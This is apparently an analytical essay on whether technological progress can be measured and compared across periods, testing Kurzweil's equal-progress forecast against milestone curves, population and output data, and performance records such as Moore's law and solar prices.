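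Raising a quantity to the power *k* divides its doubling time by *k*. Luce and Suppes report that Stevens called measures that allow such changes log-interval scales. Some claims stay true after such a change. If density has a constant doubling time, length has a constant halving time. If density doubled ten times in one period and twice in another, the ratio of halvings in length is also five to one. An equal-progress claim based on such ratios can therefore hold whichever of these quantities the speaker picks, even though the doubling time depends on that choice. A shorter doubling time doesn't by itself show that chips are improving faster than batteries, since a different choice of quantity for either could reverse the result.

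### Weighing one field against another

Technology as a whole includes many fields, so a claim about its progress needs a way to combine them. The table uses invented scores for three fields, assuming each already has its own interval scale. It gives two possible versions of 2000–2020, which differ only in computing.

| | 1900–2000 | 2000–2020, slow computing | 2000–2020, fast computing |
|---|---|---|---|
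| Transport | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Medicine | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Computing | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Total, equal weights | 19 | 8 | 19 |
| Total, computing counted double | 24 | 11 | 33 |
| Total, computing counted half | 16.5 | 6.5 | 12 |

With slow computing, the century brought more progress in every field, so it brought more overall however people weight the fields, as long as every weight is positive. With fast computing, the century is ahead by 7 in transport and 2 in medicine but behind by 9 in computing. It then brought more progress overall only if 7*w*ₜ + 2*w*ₘ is greater than 9*w*꜀, where the *w*s are the weights of transport, medicine and computing. Kurzweil's forecast is exactly right if the weights are equal. It underestimates progress if the weight of computing is doubled and overestimates it if that weight is halved.

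Equal weights aren't neutral, because the unit of an interval scale is arbitrary. If someone graded computing in points half the size, every computing score would double, which has the same effect as doubling computing's weight. Comparing growth factors instead of differences removes the units, but the result then depends on whether one measures density or length, because squaring a quantity doubles its weight in any average of growth rates.

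The weights must come from outside the separate scales. Economists use prices. Another approach is additive conjoint measurement, which Luce and Suppes trace to work by Gérard Debreu and by Luce and John Tukey in the early 1960s. Judges rank whole combinations, such as 2020 medicine with 1950 computing and 1950 medicine with 2020 computing. If their rankings meet certain conditions, they yield a scale for every field in a common unit, which also determines the weights.

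With three fields, the main condition is that a judge's trade-off between any two doesn't depend on the level of the third. Technologies often violate this. Better computers make hospital scanners more useful, so a judge may give up more transport for the same medical equipment in a world with good computers. No fixed set of weights can represent that judge's trade-offs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related view from Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt, who argue that concepts such as poverty have too many sides to fit on a single scale without losing meaning. They recommend a table of indicators, or different measures for different purposes. If technology is such a concept, a claim about "progress" is several claims, some of which may be true and others false.

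### How far rough comparisons go

A pragmatist would object that these standards are too strict for everyday use. People can see without an interval scale that the nineteenth century brought more technological progress than the year 2019. An ordinal scale technically allows a rescaling on which 2019 brought more, but no sensible person would accept that rescaling.

The best support for this reply comes from Larroulet Philippi, who argues that researchers almost never know only the order, since they usually have some idea of how unequal the gaps could be. For example, Friedrich Mohs thought the steps on his hardness scale were roughly similar in size, apart from the last one, and later measurements largely confirmed this. Many real scales therefore lie between ordinal and interval.

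Partial knowledge of this kind can be enough to test an equal-progress claim. Suppose historians agreed that no decade since 1900 brought more than three times as much progress as any other. The twentieth century would then have brought at least ten times the progress of the slowest decade, and 2000–2020 at most six times. Kurzweil's forecast would be false, even though nobody had measured any decade exactly. For the forecast to be true, at least one decade after 2000 must have brought at least five times as much progress as some decade of the twentieth century.

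Two periods can also sometimes be compared if the index is known to have diminishing returns, meaning that each further point represents no more progress than the one before. If such an index rose by 9 points in a century and by 9 or fewer in the next twenty years, the twenty years can't have brought more progress than the century. If it rose by 12 in those twenty years, we can't tell which period brought more, because the 12 points may represent less progress than the earlier 9.

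The pragmatist's reply works well for large differences but badly for equality. If the measured ratio between two periods could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a ratio of ten to one still shows which period brought more progress, but a ratio of one to one could mean that one period brought anywhere from a third as much progress as the other to three times as much.

Rough estimates are even less useful for long extrapolations, because the errors multiply. Someone might reasonably judge that the rate of progress grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 each decade, which seems close to Kurzweil's doubling. After a century, the rate would be 58 times the original at the lower figure and about 9,500 times at the higher one.

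## Curves fitted to milestones, population and output over thousands of years

Some researchers have tried to measure progress by the time between turning points in history, because lengths of time form a ratio scale. If all the turning points are equally important, shorter gaps mean faster progress, and nobody has to grade individual inventions.

### Thirteen lists and two curves

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis merged thirteen lists of major events from the Big Bang to the Internet. One was the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which scales the history of the universe to one year. Others came from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and the thirteenth was Modis's own. Together the lists contained 302 dates. Modis sorted these into time slots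 that lengthen geometrically towards the past and took the peak of each cluster as one milestone, for a total of 28.

He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the number of years until the next one. If every milestone has the same importance *I*, the complexity added is

Δ*C* = *I*/Δ*T*

where Δ*T* is the gap that follows. A milestone with 50 quiet years after it adds twice as much complexity as one with 100. Modis defended the assumption of equal importance by saying that he had kept only the most important events, so that the differences between them would be small compared with their average. But the wheel and the transistor could both belong on any short list and still differ tenfold in importance. His method also never measures complexity separately from the dates. "Complexity" here is another name for the inverse of a gap.

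Modis fitted two curves to the 27 values, with each milestone's number in the sequence, not its year, on the horizontal axis. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the last, so each gap between milestones is 47 percent as long as the one before. On the logistic curve, accumulated complexity follows an S-shape, and the amount each milestone adds rises to a peak and then falls. Modis gave the logistic fit a confidence level of 70 percent and the exponential 30 percent, so the data favoured the logistic curve but did not rule out the exponential.

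The exponential curve predicted that the next gaps between milestones would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years. Like Bess's sequence, the series has a finite sum, about 25 years, so the growth is hyperbolic in calendar time. Modis remarked that people still alive in 2026 would have seen all the change that could ever happen, and he considered this a weakness of the curve. The logistic curve placed the fastest change around 1990 and predicted that the next three gaps would be 38, 45 and 69 years.

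Very few dates separate the two curves. At milestone 20, the logistic lies less than half a percent below the exponential it started out as, but at milestone 27 it lies 56 percent below. These are the last gaps in Modis's list:

| From | To | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | Industrial revolution | 314 |
| Industrial revolution | Modern physics, car, aeroplane | 125 |
| Modern physics, car, aeroplane | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 |
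| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | Internet, human genome | 45 |

The first three gaps shrink faster than the exponential predicts. Only the fourth is longer than predicted, at 45 years instead of about 23. If Modis had counted the microprocessor of 1971 as a milestone, that gap would have split into 21 and 24 years, and the slowdown would have started one milestone later. Modis also largely chose the twentieth-century dates himself. He explained that he added his own list partly because the other compilers had neglected that century, except for Sagan, whose calendar was too coarse for it.

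A reviewer pointed Modis to a similar list of thirteen events by Richard Coren. A logistic curve fitted that list too, but it peaked around 1860, while Modis's own peaked in 1990. Modis called this exceptionally good agreement, given how few events Coren had used. The 130-year gap is small on a scale of billions of years, but it is longer than Kurzweil's two periods combined.

### Who decides what counts

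Modis (2020) checked the two forecasts eighteen years later, in an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential curve had predicted that the Internet milestone of 1995 would be followed by others in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. The logistic curve had predicted the next milestone for about 2033. He concluded that there was no need for the idea of a singularity.

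This is a real test because Modis had published the dates in advance, but he also judged the result himself. Someone who wanted the exponential to pass could have nominated the smartphone (2007), gene editing with CRISPR (2012) and the transformer (2017), the design behind today's language models. Modis's definition cannot settle this disagreement, because it makes a milestone's importance depend on how much time passes before the next one.

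In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone of 2023, comparable to the Internet and ten years earlier than the next milestone had been expected. This time he used only human history, starting with the domestication of fire, and grouped 128 events into 14 milestones. He took 25 of the events from ChatGPT, after checking and editing them. He also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates. Four well-known scientists, two of them laureates, each suggested one or two additions. Their advice helps in deciding which events to include, but it doesn't help justify the assumption that all 14 milestones are equally important, on which the complexity figures depend.

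The gaps between milestones since the industrial revolution are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, according to the dates in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026). The shortest gap in the record thus began after 1990, when the earlier fit showed change already slowing. Modis fitted the logistic again with the new milestone and found another close match, but the extra milestone moved the peak 25 years later, to milestone number 13.71, or about 2015. The new curve predicts the next milestone for about 2050, with AI adding more complexity than the Internet did. The figure for AI's complexity is also a forecast, because it depends on a gap that hasn't ended.

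### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

Kurzweil reproduced a version of Modis's first list in his 2005 book as evidence of exponential progress. The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that in calendar time the trend is hyperbolic. He divided one year by each gap to get a rate in milestones per year, then searched for the end date that gave the closest fit. The result was

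*y* = 2.054/*x*^1.003

where *y* is the rate and *x* is the number of years remaining until 2029. The curve accounts for 99.89 percent of the variation (R² = 0.9989), from the birth of the Milky Way to the Internet. Since the exponent is almost exactly 1, cutting the remaining time to a tenth raises the rate tenfold. Around 1829 the formula gives one milestone a century, and around AD 29 one per thousand years.

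Modis treats 1/Δ*T* as the complexity that one milestone adds, so later milestones add more. Korotayev uses the same number as the rate at which milestones occur and counts each milestone as one unit, so only their frequency rises.

Korotayev's version of the formula can be applied to Kurzweil's forecast. The number of milestones in a period is the area under the curve, 2.054 × ln(*x*₁/*x*₂), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the years remaining at the period's start and end. This gives 3.1 milestones for 1900–2000 and 2.4 for 2000–2020, so the twenty years should have brought nearly four fifths as much progress as the century. Modis's dates put three milestones in the first period and none in the second. Counts this small are easily changed, however. If Modis had dated AI to 2020 instead of 2023, the second period would have had one milestone.

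A second list of milestones, compiled by the physicist Alexander Panov, gives nearly the same curve. Panov worked in Moscow without knowing of Modis and chose twenty turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, found that the two lists share no sources and differ considerably. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of the dates match. The curve fitted to Panov's list is *y* = 1.886/*x*^1.01, with an end date of 2027 and an R² of 0.9991. Korotayev had at first distrusted both lists, but the agreement between their curves persuaded him that they reflected a real law of acceleration.

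### The chronicler's rule

The way events are chosen could also explain the agreement. A chronicler who remembers recent history in detail and distant history only in outline might pick events each half as old as the one before.

| Years before the present (*x*) | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the next event | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
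| Events per year (*y*) | 1/8,000 | 1/4,000 | 1/2,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/500 | 1/250 |

In every column *y* = 2/*x*, which is nearly identical to Korotayev's formula. The chronicler would produce this table even if important events had happened at a steady rate.

An e-fold is a stretch of time over which an event's age changes by a factor of *e*, about 2.72. In general, a chronicler who picks *k* events per e-fold lists *k* × ln(*a*/*b*) events between the ages *a* and *b*. The density of events at age *x* is then *k*/*x*, a hyperbola that becomes infinite at the chronicler's own date. Korotayev's constant of 2.054 corresponds to about one and a half events per e-fold, rather than two, because he calculates each rate from the whole gap that follows an event.

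In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that people and history books may give the same amount of memory to the period between two and four lifetimes ago as to the next period back, which is twice as long. This would explain why every age has had prophets who thought the end was near. In an essay on the history of AI, *2006* (2007), he listed revolutions since the invention of writing, with each interval half as long as the previous one to within about 10 percent. He then warned that people may find the patterns they want and ignore the rest.

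Modis's method nearly follows the chronicler's rule. Going back in time, each of his time slots is longer than the last by a constant factor, and he chose the slots so that each would contain one cluster. With one milestone per slot, the milestones are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which produces a hyperbola. Sagan, as Modis noticed, seems instead to have reported what happened in each second of his Cosmic Calendar. A second represents about 475 years, so his last 5,000 years contain one event roughly every 500 years, with no acceleration.

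The closeness of the fits is also weaker evidence than it seems. The events range in age from a few years to ten billion years, and on logarithmic axes that range hides any irregularity. If each gap took up a random 20 to 80 percent of the time left before the end date, a straight line on those axes would still explain more than 99 percent of the variation. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, obtained an even closer fit (R² = 0.999996) for a list of events after the Big Bang, where the same formula runs in reverse and change slows down. He sees a deep symmetry between the slowdown and the acceleration. It may equally be that any list spread over many powers of ten will fit this formula.

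If the chronicler's rule applies, lists compiled at different times should give different end dates, each close to the time of compilation. Korotayev collected several of these dates. The historian Henry Adams, writing in 1909, calculated 1921, although a second version of his calculation gave 2025. Sergey Grinchenko calculated 1981 in a 2001 work, and Panov's own method gave 2004. Modis and Panov compiled their lists within about a year of each other, so under the rule their end dates should also be close together.

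Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2020), in *Dynamics of Technological Growth Rate and the Forthcoming Singularity*, fitted a hyperbola to 40,000 years of technological turning points and got a singularity date of 2018. When they added the future turning points they expected from their theory of history, the date moved to 2106.

Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, answers the objection, which he frames in terms of the Weber–Fechner law. Under this law, a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so equal ratios feel like equal steps. Applied to time, it would make the interval from 1,000 to 500 years ago feel as long as the one from 100 to 50. Korotayev accepts that this effect can produce hyperbolic lists of milestones, but attributes the pattern in the Modis and Panov lists mainly to real acceleration.

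Korotayev's best evidence is world population, which rose along the same kind of curve until the early 1970s and does not depend on anyone's choice of turning points. He found a correlation of 0.997 between population and the rate of change in Panov's list, but this adds little because any two series that rise steeply towards 2027 will correlate closely. Population growth is still a separate reason to think that human history sped up, though it is not evidence about the billions of years before humans. It also can't show how much of the curve in Panov's list reflects real change and how much reflects better memory of recent events, and an equal-progress claim depends on that proportion.

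### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The population curve goes back to a 1960 article in Science by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. According to Korotayev, they fitted the following formula to estimates of world population from AD 1 to 1958:

*N* = *C*/(*t*\* − *t*)^0.99

The best-fitting end date *t*\* was 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, which appears in the paper's title after the word "Doomsday". Korotayev uses a simpler version with an exponent of 1, in which population in billions is 215 divided by the number of years left until 2027. The table compares this version with the actual population.

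| | 1900 | 1960 | 1980 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola (billions) | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 30.7 |
| Actual population (billions) | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| Growth per year on the hyperbola | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 14% |

The date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. Korotayev thinks that von Foerster and his colleagues never expected an infinite population and meant only that a pattern many centuries old was about to end. The pattern ended soon after they published. Population growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent.

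If the hyperbola had held, Kurzweil's forecast would have matched population growth well when measured by ratio. Population would have grown 4.7-fold in the twentieth century and 3.9-fold in the next twenty years, which is nearly equal. But those twenty years would have added more than three times as many people as the twentieth century did.

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered an explanation for the curve. A new idea costs the same to invent however many people use it, and a larger population has more potential inventors. Kremer therefore assumed that the percentage growth of technology *A* is proportional to population *N*:

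*A′/A* = *gN*

He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that before modern times population rose until it had used up whatever extra food the new technology provided. Population then grows at a fixed multiple *k* of the growth rate of technology:

*N′/N* = *kgN*, or *N′* = *kgN*²

This is Sandberg's growth rule with φ = 2, and its solution is a hyperbola. Kremer tested it by comparing the population growth rate with population size in estimates reaching back a million years, and found the two roughly proportional for most of that time.

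Kremer's second test does not depend on the shape of a curve. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when Europeans arrived, and they did. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a close curve fit, although there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

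The slowdown affects Kremer's second assumption more directly than his first. As people grew richer, they had fewer children, and population no longer rose enough to absorb every gain in technology. If *N* levels off, *A′/A* = *gN* becomes constant, so technology grows exponentially instead of following a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. This is true even if Kremer's theory about inventors is correct.

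### A smooth curve or a staircase

World output is a closer proxy for technology than population is, but for most of history the two series are nearly the same. Economists have almost no direct evidence of incomes before about 1500, so they typically estimate output by multiplying estimated population by an assumed income per person close to subsistence. Fitting a curve to ancient output therefore largely repeats the fit to ancient population.

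In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) fitted a combination of exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Three curves were enough, one each for the hunting, farming and industrial modes of growth. Output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, about every 900 years under farming and, according to Hanson's later summaries, about every fifteen years under industry. Each later mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before it.

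Hanson's modes also imply an equal-progress claim. Each multiplied world output by a few hundred, so measured by ratio, some two million years of hunting produced about as much growth as several thousand years of farming. A forecaster can safely extend the doubling time within a mode, where it stays constant, but can't use it to predict growth across a transition to another mode. From only two earlier transitions, Hanson suggested with little confidence that a further mode might start within a century and double output in days or weeks.

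David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, returned to the smooth curve but added random shocks. The growth rate depends on the level of output, as in Sandberg's rule, while the shocks push output up or down, and their effects carry over into later years. Earlier fits treated every data point as a separate measurement scattered around a fixed curve. Roodman instead chose the parameter values that made the whole observed path, from 10,000 BC to 2019, most probable. His model estimates from the data whether growth is exponential or faster, and it gives a range of possible futures.

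The data favoured faster-than-exponential growth, and in half of the simulated futures output reached infinity by 2047. Since infinite output is impossible, Roodman took this as a sign that steady growth is unstable over long periods, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources to the model, the economy could collapse as well as explode. Growth since about 1970 has been lower than the model predicts from the earlier record.

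On a simple logarithmic fit, by contrast, the slowdown almost disappears. The hyperbola overestimates the population of 2020 by a factor of four, but this barely affects R² because population has risen more than a thousandfold since the end of the last ice age. For forecasting, however, the last sixty years matter most. Korotayev similarly reports that a hyperbolic fit to world output had its singularity in 2005, and he dates the turn towards slower growth to 1973.

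Hanson's sequence of growth modes fits these decades better, because growth should be steady once a mode has fully taken over. The fit is still imperfect, since world output has lately taken about twenty years to double instead of fifteen.

Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the ancient data can't support the smooth curve. Many of the early figures are little more than guesses, and without them the evidence for continuous acceleration consists mostly of one large jump around the industrial revolution, which a series of abrupt steps would explain as well as a smooth curve does.

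The published ranges for ancient population support him. The estimates compiled by the US Census Bureau run from 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BC, from 170 to 400 million for AD 1, and from 425 to 540 million for 1500. Within these ranges, growth could have sped up or slowed down after AD 1. If population rose from 10 million to 170 million and then to 540 million, the growth rate almost tripled. If it rose from 1 million to 400 million and then to 425 million, the growth rate fell to a fifteenth of its earlier level. Modern growth is so much faster that any choice of figures shows an overall speed-up from ancient to modern times, but the pattern of growth in between depends on which figures are used.

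### World output since 1900

Estimates of output are more reliable for the twentieth century. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world output at about $2 trillion in 1900 and $37 trillion in 2000, in 1990 prices and adjusted for differences in purchasing power between countries. Extending the 2000 figure at about 3.3 percent a year, roughly the International Monetary Fund's growth figure for 2000 to 2020, gives $71 trillion in 2020.

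| | 1900 | 2000 | 2020 | Gain, 1900–2000 | Gain, 2000–2020 | Growth, 1900–2000 | Growth, 2000–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output ($ trillion) | 2 | 37 | 71 | 35 | 34 | 18.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Population (billions) | 1.6 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 3.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Output per person ($) | 1,250 | 6,070 | 9,100 | 4,820 | 3,030 | 4.9-fold | 1.5-fold |

Output grew by $35 trillion over the century and by $34 trillion over the next twenty years, so Kurzweil's forecast was almost exactly right in absolute terms. It was badly wrong in proportional terms, because output doubled 4.2 times over the century and a little less than once in the next twenty years.

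The success, when progress is measured by the difference in output, required hardly any acceleration. Output in 1900 was only about 5 percent of output in 2000, so output had to almost double in the twenty years after 2000 to match the century's gain. Growth averaged about 3 percent a year over the century, and at that pace the next twenty years would have brought more than four fifths of the century's gain.

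The near-perfect match also depends on how economists combine countries' output. If they convert currencies at market exchange rates, fast-growing China and India count for less, so world growth after 2000 drops to about 2.7 percent a year and the later gain falls to about three quarters of the earlier one. Part of the gain in both periods also came from population growth, which can raise output without better technology. Output per person rose by $4,820 in the century and by $3,030 in the next twenty years, or 63 percent as much. Measured in doublings, the later increase was about a quarter of the earlier one.

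## Performance records of single technologies

World output depends on population and investment as well as technology. A record of one technology is simpler because it tracks a single quantity, such as the price per watt of solar panels. Most quoted doubling times come from such records.

### From a price record to a doubling time

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and $0.82 in 2013. Adjusted for inflation, the price fell 2,330-fold in 57 years. The natural logarithm of 2,330 is 7.75, so the price fell by an average of 0.136 log units a year. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 (0.69) by 0.136 gives a halving time of about five years.

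This calculation uses only the first and last prices, either of which could be unusual. Analysts therefore usually plot the natural logarithm of every year's price against time and fit a straight line to the points, because a constant percentage fall appears as a straight line on this plot. The slope still depends on the starting year. Since 1980, the logarithm of solar prices has fallen by about 0.10 a year, which means a halving time of about seven years.

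The next step is to check the residuals, the distances between the points and the line. On a chart of rising performance, points above the line at both ends and below it in the middle mean that growth is speeding up. A sharp bend means that one line has been fitted to two different trends.

Progress in computing sped up sharply around 1945. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) compares 253 devices with a person calculating by hand. The price of computing power fell by 0.6 percent a year before 1945 and by 45 percent a year in the decade after it. (These are logarithmic rates, so 45 percent means 1.57 times as much computing per dollar each year.) The average from 1850 to 2006 was 19 percent a year, which is far above the rate before 1945 and below the rate in every decade since.

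Moore's law is the most famous of these lines. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a given area of chip had doubled every year. He later lowered his forecast, to a doubling every 18 months according to Nordhaus, or every two years according to Farmer and Lafond. Over twenty years, doubling every 18 months multiplies the number of transistors by about 10,000, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about 1,000.

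Transistor counts are also an unreliable guide to what computers can do. Nordhaus found that performance grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law from 1982 to 2001. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that performance has since grown more slowly than Moore's law. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so engineers could add more of them without overheating the chip. After that, clock speeds stalled, and many of the gains came from putting several processors on one chip, which helps only with work that can be done in parallel. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that better performance in the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI has generally come with higher energy use and prices.

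### How well the lines predict

A trend line that fits past data well can still forecast badly, so a stricter test is to fit it to early data and check it against later data. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. For each past year, they fitted six rules to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with actual costs. The rules included a general version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law (Theodore Wright, 1936), under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

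Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues dropped a rule that combined both laws because it forecast poorly, even though it fitted past data well.

The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls as e^(−*at*) and cumulative production grows as e^(*gt*), then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −*a*/*g*. With *a* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.30, each doubling of production cuts cost by 21 percent, and we can't tell from the data whether time or production is responsible. The difference matters for long forecasts because, under Wright's law, the halving time stays constant only while production keeps growing at the same rate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, later developed a method for forecasting a range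 of outcomes from production.

Farmer and Lafond studied how errors grow with the length of the forecast. In their model the logarithm of cost moves by a constant amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and forecasts *τ* years ahead, the squared error grows roughly in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

Forecast error comes from accumulated shocks and from error in the estimated trend. Error in the trend becomes the larger source once the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

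The model was tested on 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years, each made from only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the forecast horizon as predicted when the model allowed one year's shock to carry over into the next. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this.

For solar panels, the model fitted to 33 yearly changes has a typical error (one standard deviation) of about a factor of three after twenty years. The error would grow to about a factor of 60 after a century, but nobody has tested the model over that long a period. The records that Nagy and colleagues used cover only 10 to 39 years, which is too short to establish that a doubling time stays constant for a century.

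Fast-improving technologies are also less predictable, as this selection from Farmer and Lafond's data illustrates.

| Technology | Years of data | Yearly fall in log cost | Halving time | Yearly noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | 10 months | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 0.58 | 1.2 years | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 1.4 years | 0.24 |
| Solar panels | 34 | 0.10 | 7 years | 0.15 |
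| Beer, Japan | 18 | 0.03 | 23 years | 0.05 |
| Milk, US | 79 | 0.02 | 35 years | 0.02 |

### How widely the rates differ

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) reports measured improvement rates of 3 to 65 percent a year. In its model, inventors combine existing ideas, and each new idea adds to the stock available for combination, which produces exponential growth in all fields. The rates differ partly because the components of some designs are more interdependent. In a machine that carries power, changing one component often forces changes to several more, and engineers must also deal with side effects such as waste heat. Information-processing chips separate more easily into independent parts. Scaling laws also contribute to the differences, because shrinking or enlarging a design improves some technologies much more than others.

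Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended the range by sorting 97 percent of US patents into 1,757 technologies. Their estimates run from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 percent for managing networks of client-server applications. For most of these fields, they inferred the rate from how central the field's patents are in the citation network instead of measuring performance. They calibrated that relationship on 30 technologies with measured records.

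The top estimate is more than three times the fastest measured rate that Basnet and Magee reported. Most of the fastest fields are in software, where researchers have rarely measured performance over long periods. The slower estimates are probably safer to rely on.

With rates this far apart, a simple average of performance levels soon reflects only the fastest technologies. If two technologies start at 1, and one improves by 3 percent a year and the other by 65 percent, they reach 1.8 and about 22,000 after twenty years.

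### Eight hundred years of small arms

Some technologies have no obvious measure of performance. A longbow, a musket and an assault rifle all let one soldier shoot at an enemy, but no single property improved steadily from one to the next. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, therefore looked for a combination of properties that improved steadily. They collected data on more than 120 weapons and scored each by multiplying projectile speed *V*, effective range *D*, projectile mass *M* and rate of fire *R*, each raised to a power. They fitted the powers and the growth curve together, to bring the weapons as close to the curve as possible. Raising the whole score to another power would give an equivalent score, so they fixed the power of speed at 2, as in kinetic energy.

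They repeated this for five growth models. In the first, the score grows exponentially. In the second and third, its logarithm grows with the square and the cube of time, respectively. The fourth is a double exponential, and the fifth is exponential with a faster rate after 1832. The BIC measures fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better. The forecast error is an average over tests using only data from before 1800 or 1900.

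| Model | Power of rate of fire | R² | BIC | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.02 | 0.942 | −303 | 13.3% |
| Quadratic exponential | 0.39 | 0.955 | −326 | 11.2% |
| Cubic exponential | 0.92 | 0.950 | −315 | 17.9% |
| Double exponential | 0.37 | 0.955 | −318 | 11.4% |
| Exponential with a break in 1832 | 0.65 | 0.961 | −334 | 15.3% |

All five models fit closely because the powers could be adjusted to suit each curve. The rate of fire rose from 7 rounds a minute for an 1870 rifle to 700 for a 2008 assault rifle. This hundredfold rise multiplies the score by 1.1 in the exponential model, 6 in the quadratic and 69 in the cubic. The models therefore describe different measures as well as different rates of growth, and the high R² values are weak evidence that small arms follow any particular law.

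Kott and colleagues rejected the exponential because it gives almost no weight to rate of fire, which weapon designers have worked hard to raise. This argument is reasonable, but it is based on knowledge of weapons, not on the fit. They judged the quadratic model best overall, although the model with a break has a better R² and BIC. The break model's larger forecast error supports their choice, but a forecaster in 1800 could not have known about a break in 1832. The data don't settle whether growth sped up continuously or in one step, the same problem that arose with world output.

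In the quadratic model, the score's doubling time falls from about 180 years in 1300 to 23 years in 2000. The modeled score rises 17-fold from 1900 to 2000 and 1.9-fold from 2000 to 2020. In absolute terms, the gain from 2000 to 2020 is about nine tenths of the gain over the previous century, so Kurzweil's forecast of equal progress nearly holds. It fails if progress is measured by ratio, because the score goes through 4.1 doublings in the first period and only 0.9 in the second.

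The near-match comes from the curve, not from actual rifles. The highest-scoring weapon in the data has a base-10 log score of 6.18, a level the curve passed in about 1991. Every later weapon in the data falls below the curve. Kott and colleagues also warn that raising the score does not by itself make a weapon better.

### Which quantities people chart

Researchers can only plot a quantity that someone has recorded for years in a stable unit, and they have more reason to plot it if it is improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including crude oil, refined cane sugar and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. That was sensible for a study of improving technologies, but the remaining 53 can't show how common steady improvement is. Coal, which they discuss separately, has an inflation-adjusted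 price close to its 1890 level.

Selection can also hide progress. The price record for television sets leaves out most of the improvement in the sets, and a field such as clinical medicine may have no long performance record.

Even an accurate record may describe only a small part of what people use. Nordhaus reports that a Dell computer cost $809 in late 2005, including $218 for the processor. If the same processor had become a thousand times cheaper, the computer would still have cost $591, a saving of 27 percent. Solar panels have likewise fallen in price faster than the rest of a solar power system.

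Nordhaus makes the same point about the whole economy. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000, so the same rate of improvement contributed far less to living standards in 1945. He also thought that as computation became cheaper, people probably used it for less and less valuable purposes. A trillionfold gain in computing could therefore have raised welfare only modestly.

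### Comparing AI with other technologies

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a ranking of technologies by how fast they became cheaper. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks had fallen by 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. He used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and for each date he took the cost of the cheapest way to reach the score.

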